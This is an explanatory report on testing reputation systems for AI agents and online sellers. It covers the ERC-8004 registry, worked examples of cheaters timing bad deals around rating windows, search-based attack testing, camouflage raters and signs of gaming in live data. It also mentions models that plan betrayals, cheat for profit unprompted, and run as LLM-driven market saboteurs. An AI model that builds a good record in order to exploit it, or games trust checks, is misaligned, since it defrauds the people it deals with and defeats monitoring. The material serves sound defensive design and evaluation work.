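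Models can plan a betrayal, and some cheat for profit without being told to. But the experiments last about ten rounds, and a good record often earns nothing, so models have little reason to build a reputation before cheating. The lack of an example of a model earning a good reputation and then exploiting it is therefore weak evidence that models wouldn't do so in a market where trust was valuable.

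### What ERC-8004 records

A public registry for AI agents is already running. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for recording agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a public database that no single company controls. Its contracts have been live since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). It consists of three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a description of what it does.
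- The Reputation Registry stores clients' feedback in a short form, with room for a link to more detailed evidence elsewhere.
- The Validation Registry records the results of independent checks, for example by someone who runs the job again.

The Ethereum standard *ERC-8004* leaves out much of what decides whether a reputation system works. For validation, it defines only the interface for requesting and recording checks, so users have to choose the checkers and decide whether to believe them. It does not cover payments, although feedback can include proof of one. It also leaves the logic of particular applications to software outside the blockchain. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a client or marketplace consults the feedback and decides for itself whether to hire an agent. It therefore has to choose its own formula, forgetting factor and trust threshold.

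An identity in the registry is a token that its owner can transfer. A buyer could acquire an agent's number and its good record, then put a different agent behind them. A developer commenting on *ERC-8004* raised a similar concern about the model an agent runs on, which isn't part of the agent's signature. Replacing the model leaves the identity unchanged, so a rule like Mittal's would need information that the registry doesn't require.

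Users can learn little from the feedback collected so far. *AgentValve* cites an analysis of the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base blockchains, in which more than 98% of feedback had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of reviewers had accounts first funded from a shared source, which may mean that they were working together. Removing those reviewers' feedback would leave 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base with no ratings.

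One top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a threshold of 90 on all three blockchains. Under Cairn's formula, one top rating would raise a newcomer's score only from 0.50 to 0.54. But a cautious formula can't make up for missing evidence, and independent checks were still scarce in the spring of 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left out the Validation Registry because it contained too little to be useful.

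## Testing a trust model against a strategic agent

Many published tests of trust models, including Kerr and Cohen's lag attack and some of the tests of TrustGuard and Cairn, use cheats that follow a fixed schedule. A trust model can withstand all of these and still lose to an agent that chooses its own schedule. A designer can check for this in four steps:

1. State what the attacker knows, what it can do and what it wants.
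2. Calculate or search for its best plan against this particular trust model.
3. Measure the damage that plan does.
4. Run the model again with honest agents that make mistakes.

If the results lead the designer to change the model, the test has to start again, because the attacker's best plan may change too.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The safest assumption is that the attacker knows the formula, the window and the trust threshold. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) applies it to reputation and adds that attackers combine tricks and coordinate.

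Strategic agents may also know how news about them travels. Sirur and Muller describe three types of lag attacker. The first knows every past and future contact between users, the second knows only past contacts, and the third knows only when it gets a chance to act. Nobody can see the future, but Sirur and Muller analyse the first type because a system that withstands it will also withstand the others.

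The attacker should be able to do everything the real system allows, such as waiting, changing the size of its deals, opening new accounts and rating others falsely. Attackers usually want profit, but some just want to do harm. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) puts saboteurs run by language models into a simulated market and measures how much worse off the honest agents are than in a market without saboteurs. By the sixth version, the saboteurs' instructions included lessons from earlier runs, for example that false claims work only if they cite real trades. But the language model controlled only the saboteurs' messages and votes. The program made them cheat in every trade, so they couldn't first earn trust by trading honestly.

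### A best plan worked out by hand

In the camera market, a seller earns $10 from an honest sale and $40 by taking the money and shipping nothing. Suppose buyers pay in advance only if the plain average of the seller's latest three ratings is at least 0.7. One bad rating lowers the average to 0.67, so buyers stop paying in advance. The seller can then sell only to buyers who pay on delivery, and only at cost, so it loses $10 a sale and cannot cheat until its latest three ratings are all good. The seller's patience is 0.9, it never leaves, and every sale gets a correct rating at once.

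Dynamic programming finds the best plan by giving each possible record a value, which is the discounted income the seller can expect from then on if it always chooses well:

value of a record = the highest available (profit now + 0.9 × value of the next record).

If the seller is always honest, a clean record is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or $100. If it cheats once instead, it earns $40 now and nothing on the next three sales. It then has a clean record again, which is worth 0.9^4 × $100, or $65.61, today. The total is $105.61, so cheating once earns more than always being honest.

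A clean record must therefore be worth more than $100. Repeating the calculation with each new value until it stops changing leads to V = 40 + 0.6561V, which gives $116.31. Making one more honest sale before cheating would be worth only 10 + 0.9 × 116.31, or $114.68, so the best plan is to cheat, make three honest sales at cost, and cheat again.

With a window of five ratings, a seller with one bad rating scores 0.8 and keeps its customers. Its best plan is to cheat once, make four honest sales at full price, and cheat again just as the old bad rating drops out. Buyers never refuse it, and a clean record is worth $173.26. Right after cheating once, the seller can expect $148.07 if it waits and $142.31 if it cheats again immediately, which would put two bad ratings in the window.

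At a threshold of 0.7, the longer window helps the cheat because it allows one bad rating, while the shorter one allows none. With a threshold above 0.8, a window of five would allow none either, and this seller would always be honest. But an honest seller that loses one parcel in ten would then fall below the threshold 41% of the time.

Making refusal more costly to the seller would help only with the shorter window. If the seller lost more than $2.30 on each sale it made while buyers were refusing to pay in advance, it would be honest under a window of three. Under a window of five with the original threshold, it would still cheat, because it never incurs that loss.

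### What each measure misses

The table compares the two windows at a threshold of 0.7. The last row covers the fourth step of the test, on the assumption that the honest seller also keeps selling for payment on delivery when buyers refuse to pay in advance.

| Measure | Window of 3 | Window of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheater's average profit, relative to an honest seller's | 100% | 160% |
| Share of the cheater's sales that are cheats | 25% | 20% |
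| Burst | 1 | 2 |
| Recovery cost after one cheat, from a clean record | 3 | 0 |
| Time to detection, in cheats before buyers refuse | 1 | Never |
| Time an honest seller with 10% lost parcels spends below the threshold | 27% | 8% |

Relative profit shows whether cheating pays, but not how much buyers lose. Under the window of three, the cheater earns no more on average than an honest seller, yet a quarter of its buyers lose their money. The burst matters if the seller is about to leave, but the seller's best plan under the window of five never uses it. A recovery cost of zero is misleading because the seller must still make four honest sales before it can safely cheat again. Neither the burst nor the recovery cost covers a seller that opens a new account.

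Time to detection depends on what counts as detection, which here means refusal. It also doesn't measure what happens afterwards, such as Cairn's camouflaged agents finding work again.

A trust model that refuses nobody never wrongly refuses an honest agent, so the share of honest agents wrongly refused should always be reported alongside how many cheats the model stops. Li and colleagues report both for DynaTrust. Adding trust history raised detection by about 5–21% and cut false alarms by about 2–8%. A version that judged each message on its own wrongly flagged up to 22% of cases.

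With the five-rating window, buyers refuse an honest seller 8% of the time when 10% of its outcomes are bad, but they never refuse a cheat with 20% bad outcomes. The honest seller's accidents sometimes fall close together, while the cheat spaces its bad ratings so that the window never contains two. A test that used only sellers that cheat at random would not have revealed this.

### Searching when there are too many records

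A window of five has only 32 possible records, but larger systems need a computer search. *COMPARS* (Choo, Jiang and Yu, 2014) describes one that works with any trust model. Before each dealing, the attacker compares the possible sequences of honest dealings and cheats over its next few dealings, then takes the first step of the best one. Other users behave partly at random, so the program samples 15 possible continuations each time the attacker looks ahead. It then counts how many dealings the attacker needs to reach a profit goal, and a higher count means a better trust model.

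One study compared three trust models. EigenTrust relies heavily on a few users trusted from the start, PeerTrust gives every newcomer the top score, and TNA-SL gives extra weight to direct experience. When the attacker looked one transaction ahead, EigenTrust resisted it much better than the other two did. When the attacker looked five transactions ahead, EigenTrust did no better than TNA-SL. Testing against a simple attacker can therefore rank trust models in the wrong order.

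The attacker in these experiments could only deal honestly or cheat, and each cheat earned twice as much as an honest deal. An attacker with a slightly above-average score could reach the standard goal with six cheats. The results therefore describe a short attack better than years of cyclic cheating. Choo and colleagues varied how often buyers rated correctly, and less reliable ratings made the attack faster, especially under EigenTrust. But honest sellers never made mistakes, although the program allows for them.

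In *Tuning Evidence-Based Trust Models*, Staab and Engel (2009) choose a trust model's settings by testing them against a strategic attacker. Their example is a project that sends calculations to volunteers' computers, some of which return false results. For each combination of settings, a genetic algorithm searches for the attacker's best plan by combining and altering the most profitable plans over many generations. The designer then picks the settings that perform best against the plans found for them.

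The attacker's most common best reply, in 43% of cases, was to be honest for some rounds, return false results once, and repeat. Tuning the trust model made little difference. The project's payoff was 83.0 with the best settings, which included a forgetting factor of 0.6, and 80.9 and 81.7 with two other combinations. The search covered only plans that followed a timetable, so none could respond to the attacker's own score.

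*ReDS* (2012) considers attackers that watch their own scores in networks where computers pass on requests for data. These attackers attack when their score is high and behave well when it is low, and the paper searches for the most damaging scores at which to switch in each direction. The most effective attacker of this kind could disrupt only 7.1% of requests and had to be honest most of the time.

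Another option is to test the trust model with a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states a system can reach. *Quantitative verification of beta reputation system using PRISM probabilistic model checker* (2013) uses one to find the worst attack on the beta score. *Modeling and quantitative verification of trust systems against malicious attackers* covers attackers that can observe only part of the system, and applies the method to trust systems including Regret.

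If none of this is practical, testing several attack schedules is better than testing just one. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) tests AI agents by giving them tools that work properly at first and then turn malicious, at either a fixed or a random point. This keeps the result from depending on a single turning point, but the switch still isn't timed to benefit the attacker most.

### Where a strategic agent's score settles

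Hazard and Singh (2013), in *Macau*, judge a trust model by what happens to the score of an agent that always follows its best plan. In their tests, two agents take turns deciding whether to do each other a favour that costs the giver less than it is worth to the receiver. For each score the agent might start with, a program tries every sequence of favours and refusals and finds the most profitable one. This shows how the agent's score moves, and whether it settles at a resting value. They then apply four criteria:

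- Monotonicity: agents that are better to deal with should end up with better scores.
- Unambiguity: each type of agent should have exactly one resting score, whatever others believed about it at first.
- Accuracy: from any starting score, the next score should be close to the resting one.
- Convergence: small errors near the resting score should shrink quickly.

The table gives approximate results for three models. The first two rows differ in how the agent's reward depends on its score. Lower is better in the last two columns.

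| Trust model | Do better agents score higher? | Share of a small error left after one step | Average error, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, reward proportional to score | No, all end up alike | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Beta, reward rises faster than score | Yes | 0 or 0.9 | 0.4 |
| TRAVOS | Yes, but barely | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Estimate of the agent's patience | Yes | Below 0.1 | 0.02 |

When the reward was proportional to the beta score, no agent did any favours, and all of them used up the reputation they had. In general, the best plan against the beta score was to build up a reputation for a while, exploit it, and start again.

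The clear winner is a model that uses an agent's choices to estimate how much the agent values future income, and treats that estimate as the agent's reputation instead of counting good and bad ratings. Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, say this result is unsurprising, because the model's designers had this kind of temptation in mind. They also note that the model adapts less easily than some others to a continuous range of behaviour.

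A trust model can meet all four criteria by quickly and correctly identifying a habitual cheat, without making anyone honest, so the designer still has to measure how much cheating remains. Random errors complicate the test because they keep the score moving instead of letting it settle. Hazard and Singh suggest running many simulations and looking at the range of scores.

The agent's patience is the main practical limit on the test. To capture 95% of an agent's discounted income, the program must look 14 decisions ahead at a patience of 0.8, which gives 16,384 possible plans. At 0.9 it must look 29 ahead, which gives more than 500 million, and at 0.99 it must look 299 ahead. The 2013 tests mostly stopped at 0.8, so they provide little evidence about very patient agents, which can keep building trust for longest. Dynamic programming avoids this problem when the window is short, because it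 compares records instead of whole plans.

### Raters that pretend to be honest

Searching for the worst attack can also show that a familiar one is relatively weak. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) studies raters who tell the truth for a while and then lie, a strategy it calls a camouflage attack. It measures harm by how little information, in bits, the ratings give about what the rater saw. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

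Suppose half of all raters are honest, each rater gives two ratings, and the buyer can check afterwards whether each rating was true. Two fully reliable ratings would give the buyer two bits of information. If the dishonest raters tell the truth in their first rating and lie in their second, the first gives a full bit because all raters are truthful at that point, and the second gives none because it is equally likely to be true or false.

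If a dishonest rater lies both times, the two ratings still give one bit in total. The first rating is useless, but checking it reveals whether the rater is a liar, and the buyer can reverse a liar's second rating. In the worst attack, a dishonest rater chooses at random among lying first, lying second and lying both times. By the paper's formula, the two ratings together then give only about 0.21 bits.

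Wang, Muller and colleagues conclude that camouflage is far from the most harmful attack, whether buyers can check past ratings perfectly, imperfectly or not at all. In the worst attacks, dishonest raters are never more likely to tell the truth than to lie, even at the start.

This result doesn't apply to sellers, and the paper explicitly limits its use of "camouflage" to raters. A buyer can learn from a known liar by believing the opposite, but this doesn't help when a seller fails to deliver a camera. Losing information also isn't equivalent to losing money. A seller's honest period attracts more buyers and larger orders, which make the later theft more profitable. The rater model doesn't include this effect. A designer should therefore test dishonest raters and dishonest sellers separately, and then together.

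### Signs of gaming in live data

A trust model that passes these tests may still face an unforeseen attack, so its operator should also watch real ratings. One warning sign is bad ratings spaced at the length of the window. If the window is five sales and a seller fails at random in one sale out of five, a given failure has about an 8% chance of coming exactly five sales after the last, and three such gaps in a row have a chance of about 1 in 1,800. But among 100,000 such sellers, about 55 would show this pattern by chance in any given set of three gaps. A regular fault could also cause it, such as a courier that loses parcels every Monday when the window is seven days. To distinguish cheating from a regular fault, the operator can change the window for a random group of sellers and check whether the spacing of their bad ratings changes to match, as it will for a cheat that knows about the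 change.

Another sign is a jump in deal size soon after a seller passes the threshold, as in a value-imbalance scheme. But buyers place larger orders with sellers they trust, and some sites raise a seller's limits at that point. It helps to know whether the seller or its buyers asked for the larger deals, and whether complaints per dollar rose afterwards.

A seller may also stop trading after a run of good ratings and then return with many offers at once. Someone planning a lag attack would do this to let the good ratings spread, but a seller back from holiday may show the same pattern. Rising complaints may indicate exit cheating or a failing business. Lei and colleagues, citing Cabral and Hortacsu, report that complaints rise by 44% before sellers leave eBay.

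The hardest case is a seller whose score barely changes. One example is the steady liar in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, which keeps its score higher when a bad purchase costs buyers more. An honest seller with a constant rate of accidents also has a steady score, so the operator can't tell the two apart from ratings alone. The operator could buy some of the seller's goods anonymously and have an expert inspect them, which would also reveal faults that ordinary buyers never notice or report.
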